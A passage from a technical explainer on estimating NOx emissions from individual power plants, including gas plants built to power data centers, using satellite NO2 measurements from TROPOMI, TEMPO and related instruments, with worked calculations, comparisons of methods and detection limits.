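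If a narrow plume had both the average profile error and the full 30% loss, its central pixel would show about 43% of the NO2 the plant added. Someone who used that pixel without correction would estimate emissions of about 170 kg an hour for a plant that actually emits 400.

This bias is separate from the blurring that any pixel causes. A plume 1 km wide fills less than a third of a pixel 3.5 km wide, so the pixel's average is well below the plume's peak. Blurring makes a plume harder to notice, but it doesn't change the total NO2 in the image.

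### The instruments in orbit

The number of satellites that measure NO2 has grown to at least 13, according to Goldberg's *Contrasting the TEMPO and TROPOMI Views of Tropospheric NO2*. Five instruments matter most here, and three of them are in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator and can observe one region all day.

| Instrument | Coverage | Pixel size | Timing | Latest reported status |
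|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | Global | 3.5 × 5.5 km | Daily, about 13:30 local time | Operational |
| TEMPO | Most of North America | About 2 × 4.75 km | Hourly in daylight | Operational |
| GEMS | East, Southeast and much of South Asia | About 3.5 × 8 km near Seoul | Hourly in daylight | Operational |
| Sentinel-4 | Europe | About 8 × 8 km | Hourly in daylight | Commissioning (June 2026) |
| Sentinel-5 | Global | 7.5 × 7.5 km | Daily, about 09:30 local time | Commissioning (June 2026) |

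These are the pixel sizes under the best viewing conditions. TROPOMI's pixels get wider toward the edges of the strip it observes, so Beirle and colleagues discarded the outermost ones to keep the width below 11 km.

**TROPOMI** has the longest record of the five, from 2018. Its managers have not secured its future beyond 2027, and Veefkind (2026), who leads the TROPOMI team, asks for support to extend it in *S5P/TROPOMI highlights and synergies with the GEO Constellation*. Sentinel-4 and Sentinel-5 can't fully replace it for this purpose because their pixels each cover about three times the area.

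The TROPOMI record also combines several versions of the software. The Dutch weather institute lists them in TEMIS's *TROPOMI NO2 data version overview*.

| Version | Start of data | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4.0 | May 2018 | Consistent reprocessing of the early record |
| 2.5.0 | March 2023 | Corrected quality flag over snow and ice |
| 2.6.0 | November 2023 | Cloud change with unintended effects on NO2 |
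| 2.7.1 | September 2024 | Cloud change reversed, new maps of surface brightness and elevation |
| 2.8.0 | November 2024 | Better results over snow under clear skies |
| 2.9.1 | November 2025 | Adjusted spectral fit near 430 nanometres |

TEMIS advises caution with version 2.6.0 and warns that the switch to 2.9.1, the latest version in the list, may leave a visible jump in the data. Beirle and colleagues report that an earlier update raised NO2 columns by 10–40%, mainly because of changes to the cloud and surface data. A researcher who compares the air before and after a plant opened therefore needs to check whether the software changed in between. Comparing the site with similar places nearby over the same period helps to separate the plant's effect from the software's.

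TEMPO has used version 4 of its software since September 17, 2025. NASA classes the NO2 product as "provisional", meaning it is suitable for scientific publication but its validation is not finished. The team began reprocessing older data in January 2026 and expected to finish by January 2027. Version 3 will remain available until then, according to NASA Earthdata's *TEMPO version 04 level 1 2 3 data released*, so studies from 2026 may use either version.

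Liu and colleagues compared TEMPO's measurements with those from a similar spectrometer on a NASA aircraft. Version 4 of the TEMPO data accounted for 85% of the variation in the aircraft's measurements, up from 73% for version 3, and its median difference from them was −1.7%. On the East Coast, the variation accounted for rose from 49% to 62%. This is good evidence that TEMPO measures broad areas of pollution well, but it doesn't rule out a large bias over a narrow plume, because a few plume pixels barely affect a median.

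TEMPO's first mission extension ran to September 2026, and later funding depends on NASA reviews. In June, Liu and colleagues reported that the instrument was healthy and had no known limits on its lifetime. They plan to release version 5 around September 2028.

**GEMS**, a South Korean instrument, has been in orbit since February 2020 and was the first of the three geostationary instruments to launch.

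**Sentinel-4** reached orbit on July 1, 2025. According to *Copernicus Sentinel-4* (Veihelmann, 2026), contamination of its detectors caused a growing noise-like error until engineers raised the detectors' temperature in February 2026. *Sentinel-4 Level-2 First Impressions* (Loyola, 2026) shows a plume from Benghazi, Libya, as an early example of an isolated source that the instrument can track. As of June, validation was due to start in late summer for the first group of products and in the last quarter of the year for the second. Each group will be released to the public after it passes review. A software version that removes stripes was due in September or October.

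**Sentinel-5** launched on August 13, 2025. Lindstrot gives a similar schedule for its validation, and in June its data had not yet been released to the public. Together, Sentinel-5 and TROPOMI will measure almost everywhere once in the morning and once in the early afternoon.

### Cloud, snow, low sun and night

TROPOMI's usual quality filter removes pixels in which more than half the light comes from cloud. The remaining pixels may still contain some cloud, and the software has to estimate how much NO2 that cloud hides. If the software places the cloud too low, it overestimates how much of the polluted air the instrument can detect, and the NO2 column comes out too small.

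Kuhlmann and colleagues studied 18 large power plants in Europe and the United States during 2021. TROPOMI passed over each plant at least once a day, but produced only 38 to 170 usable emission estimates per plant. Cloud was a major reason. The researchers also rejected images with very light winds and many in which other sources interfered with the plume.

Winter yields far fewer usable estimates than summer. Only 12% of the usable estimates for the European plants came from winter, and 16% for the American plants. In January, only one of the six European plants had any. An annual average from TROPOMI therefore mostly reflects the warmer months, and a plant that emits more in winter could look cleaner than it is.

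Low sun is part of the cause, because its light takes a longer path through the air and more of it scatters back before reaching the lowest layer. Beirle and colleagues used only measurements with the sun within 65° of the vertical. In late December, the sun never gets that high north of about 41.6°N, just south of Chicago.

According to NASA Earthdata, TEMPO's signal-to-noise requirement for NO2 applies when the sun is within 70° of the vertical. In Memphis, the sun is that high for about five and a half hours a day in late December and nearly eleven in late June. Zoogman and colleagues consider data taken when the sun is more than 80° from the vertical unsuitable for most of the planned measurements of atmospheric chemistry.

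Bright snow reflects light back through the lowest air, which should help the measurement, but software can misclassify the snow as cloud or use the wrong brightness for it. TROPOMI's version 2.8.0 improved results over snow, and the TEMPO team plans to reduce snow errors in version 5.

TEMPO also scans at night for part of the year, but those scans record light from sources such as cities and gas flares, not NO2, so they can't show whether an operator runs extra generators after dark.

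Even in daylight, detection depends on the hour. Goldberg and his colleagues report that NO2 was higher between 9 and 10 a.m. than between 1 and 2 p.m. in more than 90% of the American census tracts they examined. TROPOMI passes over in the afternoon, when there is less background NO2 to obscure a plume, but it observes a site only once or twice a day. TEMPO can do so up to 12 times, so one cloudy hour needn't prevent a measurement that day.

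### Places without hourly measurements

TEMPO's field of view extends from Mexico City and Cuba to the Canadian oil sands. It includes the contiguous United States, where most of the planned captive plants are, but not Hawaii or most of Alaska.

GEMS and Sentinel-4 leave large gaps in hourly coverage. No suitable hourly instrument covers South America, sub-Saharan Africa, Australia, New Zealand, the Gulf states, most of Central Asia or most of Russia. The gap in the Gulf is unfortunate, because clear skies and bright desert make it one of the easiest regions for measuring NO2 from space. Researchers there must rely on TROPOMI's early afternoon pass and, once its data are public, Sentinel-5's coarser morning pass. Europe is in much the same position until Sentinel-4's NO2 data become public.

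## How is a plume turned into an emission rate for one plant?

In a steady wind, the NOx that blows across a line downwind of a plant each hour equals what the plant emits in an hour, minus what the air removes on the way. A satellite image shows how much NO2 lies along the line, and a weather model gives the wind speed. For large coal plants, estimates in the best recent studies are within about 20% of reported annual emissions on average. Other estimates are much too low, one by a factor of four. The main reasons are that satellite measurements underestimate the NO2 in narrow plumes and that researchers disagree about how much to add for the NOx that satellites can't measure.

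### The flow across a plume

The cross-sectional flux method starts with a line across the plume, at right angles to the wind. Adding up the extra NO2 along that line gives the line density, the mass of NO2 in a slice of the plume one metre thick. Multiplying the line density by the wind speed gives the mass of NO2 that crosses the line each second. Kuhlmann and colleagues then correct for chemistry:

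Q = f × u × q ÷ D

D = exp(−x ÷ (u × τ))

Here Q is the emission rate, q the line density and u the wind speed. The factor f is the ratio of NOx to NO2 in the plume. D is the share of the emitted NOx that remains at distance x downwind of the stack, which depends on x, u and the NOx lifetime τ.

Suppose a plume is 10 km across at a distance of 15 km downwind of the plant, and the NO2 in it averages 1.33 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre above the background there. The wind blows at 5 metres per second, so the air at that distance left the stack 50 minutes earlier. If the NOx lifetime is 2.5 hours, 71.7% of the NOx remains. For a plume of this age, a simulation described below gives a NOx-to-NO2 ratio of 1.57.

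| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NO2 above each square metre | 1.33 × 10¹⁹ molecules × 7.64 × 10⁻²³ g | 0.00102 g |
| Line density | 0.00102 g/m² × 10,000 m | 10.2 g/m |
| Flow of NO2 | 10.2 g/m × 5 m/s | 51 g/s, or 183 kg/h |
| Flow of NOx | 183 kg/h × 1.57 | 287 kg/h |
| Emission rate | 287 kg/h ÷ 0.717 | 400 kg/h |

At 1 g/kWh, this plant would generate 400 MW. The two chemical corrections account for more than half of the final figure. The plume is fainter than in the earlier example of a 400 kg/h plant because that example used a ratio of 1.38 and ignored losses.

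Kuhlmann and colleagues take all the pixels in a box that extends 30 km downwind and 40 km to either side, and fit a bell curve on top of a sloping straight line. This avoids having to decide where a plume with ragged edges ends. The area under the bell is the line density, and the straight line is the background. They reject the result if the bell is more than 10 km off centre or its standard width exceeds 10 km, because the software has probably fitted something other than the plume.

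Gauld and colleagues use a version that doesn't require an estimate of the NOx lifetime. They calculate the flow at many distances from the plant and average the highest fifth of the values. These values come from midway along the plume, where most of the NO has become NO2, although some NOx has already been lost by that point.

An error in the wind speed causes a nearly proportional error in the emission rate. If the wind in the example were 4 metres per second, the answer would fall from 400 to about 330 kg an hour. Kuhlmann and colleagues assume an error of 1 metre per second, which matters much more in light winds. A slow plume also takes longer to leave the box, so it needs a larger chemical correction, sometimes a factor of more than three. Kuhlmann and colleagues discard images with winds below 2 metres per second, and Gauld and colleagues set the cutoff at 3.

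Wind usually strengthens with height, so researchers also have to decide how high the plume travels. Kuhlmann and colleagues average the wind over the heights at which power plants typically release their exhaust, giving about half the weight to winds between 310 and 470 metres.

### Adding up the change along the wind

With the advection method, researchers don't need to find a plume in each image, or even know where the plant is. They look for places where the NOx column increases along the wind. Beirle and colleagues multiply the wind speed by that increase:

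A = u × (change in NOx column per metre along the wind)

A is the scalar product of the wind and the gradient of the column. It is positive where air picks up NOx and slightly negative where NOx decays. A uniform background, however high, adds nothing to A because it doesn't change along the wind.

For example, suppose the NOx column rises by 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre over 5 km, in a wind of 5 metres per second. Then A is 0.76 micrograms per square metre per second. Over a TROPOMI pixel of 3.5 by 5.5 km, that comes to 53 kg of NOx an hour. To estimate a plant's emissions, Beirle and colleagues add up these contributions within 15 km and correct for decay:

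Q = exp(t ÷ τ) × sum of (A × area)

Here t is the time the air takes to travel 15 km. For a wind of 5 metres per second and a lifetime of 2.5 hours, the correction is 1.40, which is also the average for the sources in the catalogue.

Subtracting neighbouring pixels amplifies the noise, so the method needs many images. Beirle and colleagues averaged three and a half years of TROPOMI data, from May 2018 to November 2021, to find sources. Once they knew where a source was, they could usually estimate its emissions month by month, though with larger errors. They also had to correct for hills, because air flowing up or down a slope can change the column even where nothing is emitting.

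The 15 km circle is a compromise. A larger one would give NO more time to become NO2, but it would also include more traffic and industry.

The first version of the catalogue, from 2021, listed emissions for some American power plants at only about an eighth of the official figures. The estimates in the second version are roughly three times as high, mainly because of reprocessed satellite data, the air mass factor correction and the new correction for decay.

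Both methods normally assume a steady state, in which neither the wind nor the emissions changed while the plume was forming. Hourly images make it possible to relax this assumption. In *Hourly Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Estimated From TEMPO*, Sun, Saju and colleagues (2025) used a method closely related to the advection method and added a term for the change in NO2 from one hour to the next. The added term improved the correlation between their estimates and the stack monitor readings at 10 of their 14 power plants.

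### Fitting the shape of an average plume

In the third method, researchers rotate many images so that the wind always blows the same way (wind rotation), average them, and add up the NO2 across the wind. This gives a curve of line density against distance. With perfect data, the curve would jump at the plant and then decay exponentially. Large pixels and errors in the wind direction blur the jump, so researchers fit an exponential smeared out by a bell curve, known as an exponentially modified Gaussian.

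The fit gives the total mass of NO2 in the plume, a, and the distance over which the NO2 falls to 37% of its starting value, x₀. From these come the lifetime and the emission rate:

τ = x₀ ÷ u

Q = f × a ÷ τ

If the plume holds 725 kg of NO2 and fades over 45 km in a wind of 5 metres per second, the NO2 has a lifetime of 2.5 hours. Dividing the mass by the lifetime gives 290 kg of NO2 an hour. Multiplying that by 1.38, the ratio of NOx to NO2, gives the plant's emission rate of 400 kg of NOx an hour.

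The method has the advantage of taking the lifetime from the data, but anything else that shortens the visible plume, such as a shift in the wind, also shortens the fitted lifetime. *Estimates of Power Plant NOx Emissions and Lifetimes* tested the method on 29 isolated American plants with stack monitors, using data from OMI, an older satellite instrument with much larger pixels than TROPOMI. The fitted lifetimes were too short to be the true chemical lifetimes. A simpler mass-balance calculation worked for single ozone seasons, but the fitting method's emission estimates were accurate only with averages over several years. That is a serious drawback when measuring a captive plant that started up a few months ago, although newer instruments should need less averaging.

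Kondragunta, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Urban NOx Emissions from TEMPO*, showed that the fit can work with hourly TEMPO data over cities. In one comparison from July 2025, the fit gave 803 kg an hour and aircraft measurements gave 657 kg an hour. The result depended on which data they selected and how large an area they counted as the city. As of June 2026, they had not yet tested the method against stack monitors at power plants.

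### How much NOx does the NO2 represent?

All three methods need the ratio of NOx to NO2. The usual approach is to assume that NO, NO2 and ozone have reached their daytime balance. Beirle and colleagues calculate the ratio as

f = 1 + J ÷ (k × [O3])

J is the rate at which sunlight splits NO2, k is the rate constant for the reaction of NO with ozone, and [O3] is the ozone concentration. With the sun 40° from the vertical, a temperature of 25 °C and 45 parts per billion of ozone, the formula gives 1.38. That is also the average for the 1,139 sources, with a spread of ±0.10.

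A NOx-to-NO2 ratio of 1.38 is often too low inside a plume, because more than 90% of the NOx starts as NO, which uses up ozone as it converts to NO2. If the plume has lost half its ozone, the formula gives 1.76. Nearer the stack, the gases haven't reached balance, and the ratio is higher still.

Meier, Koene and colleagues, in *A light-weight NO2-to-NOx conversion model*, used a computer model with cells 50–100 metres wide, small enough to resolve a plume. They studied simulations of four sites, each covering two days, and fitted the ratio with a formula:

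f(t) = f₀ + m × exp(−t ÷ r)

Here t is the time since the NOx left the stack, f₀ is the ratio the plume settles to, m is the initial excess over f₀, and r is the time the excess takes to shrink to 37% of its initial value. The table gives the ratios calculated from the fits.

| Simulated site | NOx emission rate | After 10 minutes | After 30 minutes | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jänschwalde power plant, Germany | 2,170 kg/h | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.31 |
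| Lipetsk steel plant, Russia | 2,990 kg/h | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| Bełchatów power plant, Poland | 3,430 kg/h | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.66 |
| Matimba and Medupi power plants, South Africa | 8,970 kg/h | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.90 |

In a wind of 5 metres per second, a plume travels 3 km in 10 minutes and 9 km in 30. The South African plume has the highest ratio throughout, mainly because it contains the most NOx and has to mix with more fresh air before its ozone recovers. Weather and the surrounding air also affect the ratio.

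Meier and colleagues then applied the formula to real TROPOMI images from 2020 and 2021. Their estimates for the three power plant sites were 48–69% of reported emissions with a constant ratio of 1.32, and 88–109% with the time-dependent ratio. This was a favourable test because each site had its own simulation, which used typical reported emissions as an input. When the researchers applied the Jänschwalde or Matimba ratios to all four sites, the estimates ranged from 10% lower to 50% higher.

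Kuhlmann and colleagues had no simulation for most of their plants, so they used the Jänschwalde formula for all 18. The formula gave an average ratio of 1.70 about 15 km downwind. Replacing 1.38 with 1.70 raises an emission estimate by 23%.

### How much NOx has already gone?

The correction for decay is at least as uncertain as the ratio. In the simulations, the NOx lifetime varied from 1 to 5 hours. For a plume 15 km from the stack in a wind of 5 metres per second, the correction factor is 1.18 if the lifetime is 5 hours and 2.30 if it is 1 hour.

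Beirle and colleagues use lifetimes that increase with latitude, based on earlier satellite measurements that found typical values of about 2 hours in the tropics and 4–6 hours farther from the equator. They assume an uncertainty of 50%, because lifetimes at the same latitude can differ a lot. Kuhlmann and colleagues use 2.5 hours everywhere in their "local" approach, which gives an average correction of 1.58.

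The study also used a "global" approach, with ratios and lifetimes from a worldwide atmospheric model. The model's cells are 2° by 2.5°, or roughly 200 km across, which dilutes a plume until it resembles ordinary polluted air. The ratio averages 1.4, and the lifetime is about 5 hours in summer and longer in winter. For the plume in the worked example, these summer values would give about 300 kg an hour instead of 400. Across the 18 plants, the local approach gave emissions 58% higher than the global one, with an uncertainty of 8 percentage points.

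Kuhlmann and colleagues' local estimates are about 70% higher than those in Beirle and colleagues' catalogue. The larger ratio and decay correction account for an increase of roughly 40%. The rest must come from other differences, including the version of the NO2 data, the wind and the area around each plant.

### Tests against reported emissions and stack monitors

Researchers test these methods on plants whose emissions they already know. Beaudry, Zhu and Cohen (2026) tested TEMPO in *Quantification of Power Plant NOx Emissions*. Gauld and colleagues summarise the results, and the table compares the 2026 study with the others.

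| Study | Instrument | Plants or sites compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhlmann and colleagues, local chemistry | TROPOMI | 18 in Europe and the US | 9% high, ± 20% |
| Kuhlmann and colleagues, global chemistry | TROPOMI | The same 18 | 31% low, ± 12% |
| Beirle and colleagues, Germany | TROPOMI | 6 away from large cities | 17% low |
| Beirle and colleagues, US | TROPOMI | 41 away from large cities | 22% low |
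| Sun and colleagues | TEMPO | 14 in the US | About 75% low |
| Beaudry and colleagues | TEMPO | Large power plants | About 30% low |

Kuhlmann and colleagues chose six European and twelve American plants that each emitted more than 3 kilotonnes of NOx a year, equivalent to an average of more than 342 kg an hour. For the American plants, they had daily readings from stack monitors. The European plants had published only annual totals, so the researchers spread these over the year in proportion to electricity output. They assumed the reported figures were accurate to within 10%.

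The 9% figure makes the satellite estimates look somewhat more accurate than they are, because it compares them with the combined emissions of all the large industrial sources within 30 km of each plant. Compared with the plant alone, the estimates were 34% too high on average, with an equally large uncertainty. Some of that excess is real NOx from neighbouring sources. But a plume blowing north picks up little from a factory 25 km to the south, which the 30 km total still includes. Kuhlmann and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant area may be smaller, in which case their estimates would exceed the total by more. Their correction can also be too large when two plumes overlap.

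Beirle and colleagues compared their estimates of annual emissions for 2018 to 2020 with reported emissions. In Germany the correlation was 0.96 for the six sites away from large cities, and the estimates were 17% too low. When they included sites near cities, the estimates were 14% too high, probably because the circles included emissions from traffic. In the United States the correlation was only 0.64. The American sites all had reported emissions above 396 kg an hour and had passed the catalogue's quality checks. Another 38 American plants above that level were not in the catalogue, so the comparison covers the plants for which the method worked best.

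Sun and colleagues had far more data, with over 15,500 hours of estimates from TEMPO's first 17 months, but their estimates were still biased low, at around a quarter of the stack monitors' readings. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of measuring NO2 columns and the NOx-to-NO2 ratio near strong sources.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that the studies start from different NO2 columns. Kuhlmann et al. and Beirle et al. adjusted the air mass factor for the plume, which raises the NO2 they attribute to a plant. Sun et al. used version 3 of TEMPO's data, while Beaudry et al. used a different TEMPO product, whose columns near strong sources are up to 25% higher than those in version 4.

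This last difference can reconcile two of the results. An estimate that is 30% too low with the higher columns would be up to 44% too low with version 4. Gauld and colleagues used version 4 and found an average low bias of 44% at seven plants, which they corrected for in their estimates for Southaven.

Chemistry alone could also explain much of the bias that Gauld and colleagues found. In the worked example, the flow of NO2 peaks about 14 km from the stack. Multiplying that peak flow by 1.38, without correcting for decay, gives around 250 kg an hour for a plant that emits 400 kg an hour. That estimate would be 37% too low even if the satellite measured NO2 perfectly.

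The corrections multiply, so a few modest differences can become a large one. Suppose one researcher multiplies the plume's NO2 by 1.61 to correct the air mass factor, uses a NOx-to-NO2 ratio of 1.70, and multiplies by 1.58 for decay. Another uses a ratio of 1.38 and makes neither of the other corrections. From the same image, the first will report about three times as much NOx as the second. Differences like these could explain most of the factor of four that Sun and colleagues found, so their result is not good evidence that TEMPO is a much worse instrument than TROPOMI.

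The good average agreement in Kuhlmann and colleagues' study also needs some caution. Their chemistry comes from two days in May at a single German plant, and they don't correct for light that travels sideways through the edges of the plume. If leaving out that correction makes the measured NO2 much too low for power plants, some other part of the calculation must be too high for the average to agree.

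Beirle and colleagues expect their estimates to be too low, by up to about 40%. The causes they list include the sideways light, errors in wind direction, and NO that has not yet converted to NO2 at the edge of the 15 km circle. Earlier aircraft measurements suggest that unconverted NO could lower the estimates by about 2% in summer, but by as much as 24% in spring and autumn when there is little ozone.

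The bias in an emission estimate depends on the season, the surrounding air and how much the plant emits. Researchers can measure the bias at plants with stack monitors and use it to correct estimates for other plants, but the correction is most reliable when those plants are similar to the monitored ones and are analysed with the same data and method.

### One overpass, a month and a year

Kuhlmann and colleagues estimated that Jänschwalde was emitting 1,850 ± 540 kg an hour on one clear day, compared with about 1,540 kg an hour based on reported emissions. An uncertainty of around 30% is fairly typical of the calculated errors for a single image. Meier and colleagues put theirs at 20–27%, while Gauld and colleagues say the random error of a single pass can exceed 50%, mostly because of the wind.

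Comparisons with known emissions suggest that the lower uncertainty estimates are too small. For Bełchatów and Matimba, the differences between Meier and colleagues' single estimates and reported emissions had a spread of 42–46%, nearly twice the calculated error. At four American plants that Kuhlmann and colleagues examined closely, single estimates typically differed from stack monitor measurements by 3 to 4.5 times the calculated uncertainty. For monthly averages, the typical difference was no more than twice the calculated uncertainty. These differences include any constant bias as well as random error.

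A monthly average has a further source of error, because the plant may have been running harder or less hard than usual when the satellite passed. Kuhlmann and colleagues allow 30% per estimate for this. They also allow 10% for errors that all the estimates share. If each estimate has a random error of 30% as well, the total error shrinks like this:

| Usable estimates | Error that averages out | Total with the shared 10% |
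|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 44% |
| 4 | 21% | 23% |
| 10 | 13% | 17% |
| 100 | 4% | 11% |

Kuhlmann and colleagues obtained about 3 to 14 usable estimates a month on average for each plant, with fewer in winter. At the Kozienice plant in Poland, the only usable estimate for January was far too high, which helped push the average bias of the monthly values to 68%. To limit the effect of such errors, they use the median of the twelve monthly values for the annual figure.

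Even so, monthly averages can be useful for following changes in emissions. At the four American plants, they accounted for 51–84% of the month-to-month variation that the stack monitors recorded. They are better for checking whether a plant's emissions have doubled than for finding their exact level, because a constant bias doesn't affect a comparison over time.

Meier and colleagues calculate errors of 4–21% for annual emissions. Beirle and colleagues give 20–40% for most sources in their catalogue, which is more realistic for a plant without a stack monitor. Their range includes 10–20% for the lifetime of nitrogen oxides and about 10% for the height at which the plume travels, and more images would not reduce either error. It excludes the effect of sideways light and other biases that they could not easily quantify.

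Annual averages can also be too high for plants that emit little for part of the year. The average leaves out days when emissions are too low for the software to find a plume, instead of counting them as low values. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspect this happened at Miami Fort in Ohio, where emissions were low in summer.

Combining TEMPO's hourly images reduces random error, and the images also show how emissions change during the day. But images from the same day often share the same wind error, so ten from one day reduce the overall error less than ten from different days.

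### From coal plants to gas plants

Most of the plants in these tests burn coal and emit far more NOx than a modern gas plant. The smallest of the 18 plants in Kuhlmann and colleagues' study averaged more than 342 kg of NOx an hour. A gas plant that emits 1 g/kWh would have to generate more than 342 MW to match that. At 0.032 g/kWh, the average for the planned data center plants in *The Power Behind AI*, it would have to generate more than 10,000 MW.

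The chemical corrections may not work well for such plants. A weaker plume uses up less ozone, so its NO should turn into NO2 sooner and its ratio should be closer to 1.38. Applying the Jänschwalde formula to a captive gas plant could therefore overestimate its emissions. The size of this error is unknown because none of the four simulated sites is a gas plant, and even the weakest emits over 2,000 kg an hour.

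The plume's height could cause an error in the same direction. Many captive plants have short stacks, and although their hot exhaust rises, it may travel lower than the exhaust of a large coal plant. Winds are usually lighter closer to the ground, so using the wind at 500 metres would overestimate the emission rate. Beirle and colleagues found that assuming 300 metres instead changed their estimates by about 10%.

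Background pollution will also cause larger relative errors for plants that emit less. If city pollution shifts an estimate by 100 kg an hour, the error is about 6% at Jänschwalde, but more than the average NOx output of a planned data center plant.

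## What is the smallest plant that can be detected?

The smallest plant that TROPOMI can detect with several years of images emits about 110 kg of NOx an hour over bright, cloudless desert, or about 400 kg an hour over most other ground. Those rates correspond to roughly 115 and 430 MW for gas turbines without a catalyst, and to more than 3,000 and about 12,000 MW for turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR). These limits are rules of thumb, since researchers have missed plants that emit more than 400 kg an hour and have detected ships that probably emit less.

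### Signal and noise

Suppose a plant emits 100 kg of NOx an hour into a wind of 5 metres per second, and its plume is 5.5 km wide, the length of one TROPOMI pixel.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per second | 100 kg/h ÷ 3,600 | 27.8 g/s |
| NOx per metre of plume | 27.8 g/s ÷ 5 m/s | 5.6 g/m |
| NOx above each square metre | 5.6 g/m ÷ 5,500 m | 0.0010 g |
| NOx molecules per square centimetre | 0.0010 g ÷ 7.64 × 10⁻²³ g ÷ 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
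| NO2 molecules per square centimetre | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.38 | About 1 × 10¹⁵ |

This is the amount before any NOx has decayed. The random error of one pixel's slant column is about 5.5 × 10¹⁴. If the instrument's sensitivity near the ground is 0.9, as in the earlier example, the error in the vertical column is 6.1 × 10¹⁴, which corresponds to 64 kg an hour for a plume of this width.

The plume is therefore about 1.6 times the random error. A single pixel that far above its surroundings is weak evidence, because random error alone would raise about one pixel in 17 as much. Five such pixels in a row downwind of a known stack are much better evidence, because their average would be 3.5 times its own random error, and chance would produce that about once in 4,000 tries. Over a perfectly even background, one clear image might be enough to detect this plant.

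Averaging more images divides the random error by the square root of their number. But the background is never perfectly even, and some of its unevenness is in the same place in every image. Suppose that, even without the plant, the air where the plume lies would contain 2 × 10¹⁴ more NO2 molecules per square centimetre than the air beside it. That difference is less than a tenth of the average column around the Southaven site before its turbines started, but it would look like a plant emitting 21 kg an hour, however many images a researcher averaged.

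The table combines the two errors and takes three times the total as the smallest plant a researcher could confidently detect.

| Overpasses averaged | Random error | Total with a fixed error of 21 kg/h | Smallest detectable plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 kg/h | 67 kg/h | 201 kg/h |
| 10 | 20 kg/h | 29 kg/h | 87 kg/h |
| 38 | 10 kg/h | 23 kg/h | 70 kg/h |
| 170 | 5 kg/h | 21 kg/h | 64 kg/h |
| 600 | 3 kg/h | 21 kg/h | 63 kg/h |

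The first ten overpasses improve the result a great deal, but increasing the number from 38 to 170 barely changes it. Kuhlmann and colleagues obtained between 38 and 170 usable overpasses per plant in a year. The fixed error in this example is only illustrative and could be several times larger near a city.

Errors that scale with the plume, such as the low bias that Sun and colleagues found with TEMPO, can't create a plume where there is no NOx. But a low bias makes a real plume look weaker, so a plant has to emit more to pass a fixed threshold.

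### Published limits

The most often quoted detection limits for TROPOMI come from *Pinpointing nitrogen oxide emissions from space* (2019), an early study by Beirle's group. The limit was about 0.11 kg per second (396 kg an hour), or 0.03 kg per second (108 kg an hour) in ideal conditions.

Beirle and colleagues kept both limits in their 2023 catalogue of NOx sources after inspecting example maps and judging that the limits still made sense. They did not derive them from a statistical model. The lower limit applies where the ground reflects more than 8% of violet-blue light, which mostly means desert, and the higher limit applies everywhere else.

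A given emission estimate now corresponds to a fainter plume, because the methods for estimating emissions have changed. For Riyadh 9, a large power plant in Saudi Arabia, the 2019 study estimated 2,230 kg an hour, and the group's later work put the 2018 average at 3,900. By the same ratio, a plume once estimated at 396 kg an hour might now be estimated at nearly 700. The newer maps are also less noisy, so researchers can plausibly detect these fainter plumes.

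Both limits apply to data averaged over up to 42 months. Beirle and colleagues found that monthly maps were usually too noisy for their software to find sources automatically. If random error were the only problem, cutting the data from 42 months to three would raise both limits by a factor of 3.7. This matters for captive plants because many have been running for less than a year.

For TEMPO, the best recent evidence comes from Gauld and colleagues, who averaged two weeks of hourly images at a time. Even after they corrected for the average bias, their estimates for seven American plants typically differed from stack monitor readings by 213 kg an hour. Their first detection at Southaven was 530 ± 220 kg an hour, about 2.4 times its uncertainty. They calculate that the turbines in the site's permit would emit about 47 kg an hour, which they say their analysis could not detect.

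Their software also requires a plume to meet several conditions. The NO2 must be at least two to three standard deviations above the background noise and form a patch of at least five pixels. The patch must begin within 10 km of the plant and lie within 25° of the downwind direction. These conditions prevent many false alarms but exclude some weak or broken plumes.

A longer average should lower TEMPO's limit. If the errors in 24 two-week estimates were independent, a year's average would have a random error of about 43 kg an hour. Three times that is 130 kg an hour, close to TROPOMI's limit over desert. This rough estimate could be too high, because some of the scatter at the seven plants comes from errors that grow with emissions, such as errors in the wind, and a weak plant might have less scatter. It could also be too low, because many captive plants have significant urban pollution nearby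 and the seven plants don't.

### The limits in megawatts

The table converts these emission rates to power output using three emission intensities. Gauld and colleagues estimated 0.93 g/kWh for the turbines without SCR at Southaven. An ordinary low-NOx burner that just meets 25 ppm emits about 0.42 g/kWh, and a simple-cycle turbine with SCR at 2 ppm emits about 0.033 g/kWh.

| Limit or detection | NOx | At 0.93 g/kWh | At 0.42 g/kWh | At 0.033 g/kWh |
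|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI, bright desert | 108 kg/h | 116 MW | 257 MW | 3,270 MW |
| TROPOMI, other ground | 396 kg/h | 426 MW | 943 MW | 12,000 MW |
| TEMPO, first detection at Southaven | 530 kg/h | 570 MW | 1,260 MW | 16,100 MW |

The 0.93 column is in nameplate megawatts, because Gauld and colleagues divided emissions by installed capacity. If the turbines ran below full power, they emitted more than 0.93 g for each kilowatt-hour they generated. The other two columns are in megawatts of actual output.

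Homer City's permit allows the whole plant to emit an average of 116 kg an hour, less than a third of TROPOMI's detection limit for ordinary ground. The average planned plant in *The Power Behind AI* would emit 62 kg an hour, below even the desert limit. But the smallest captive plant Thomas found operating in mid-2026, a 132 MW plant, would exceed the desert limit if it emitted as much for its size as Southaven's turbines without SCR.

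### Wind, ground, cloud and time

A plant emitting 100 kg an hour adds 2.4 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre over a width of 5.5 km in a wind of 2 metres per second, but only 0.5 × 10¹⁵ in a wind of 10 metres per second. The difference is smaller farther downwind, because air in a light wind takes longer to get there and loses more NOx on the way. If the NOx lifetime is 2.5 hours and the plume is still 5.5 km wide at 15 km from the stack, the plant adds 1.0 × 10¹⁵ there in the lighter wind and 0.4 × 10¹⁵ in the stronger one.

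In very light winds, NO2 builds up near the plant, which makes the plume easier to detect. Researchers discard images taken in such winds because they give unreliable emission rates, but someone who only wants to know whether a plant is running might do better to keep some of them.

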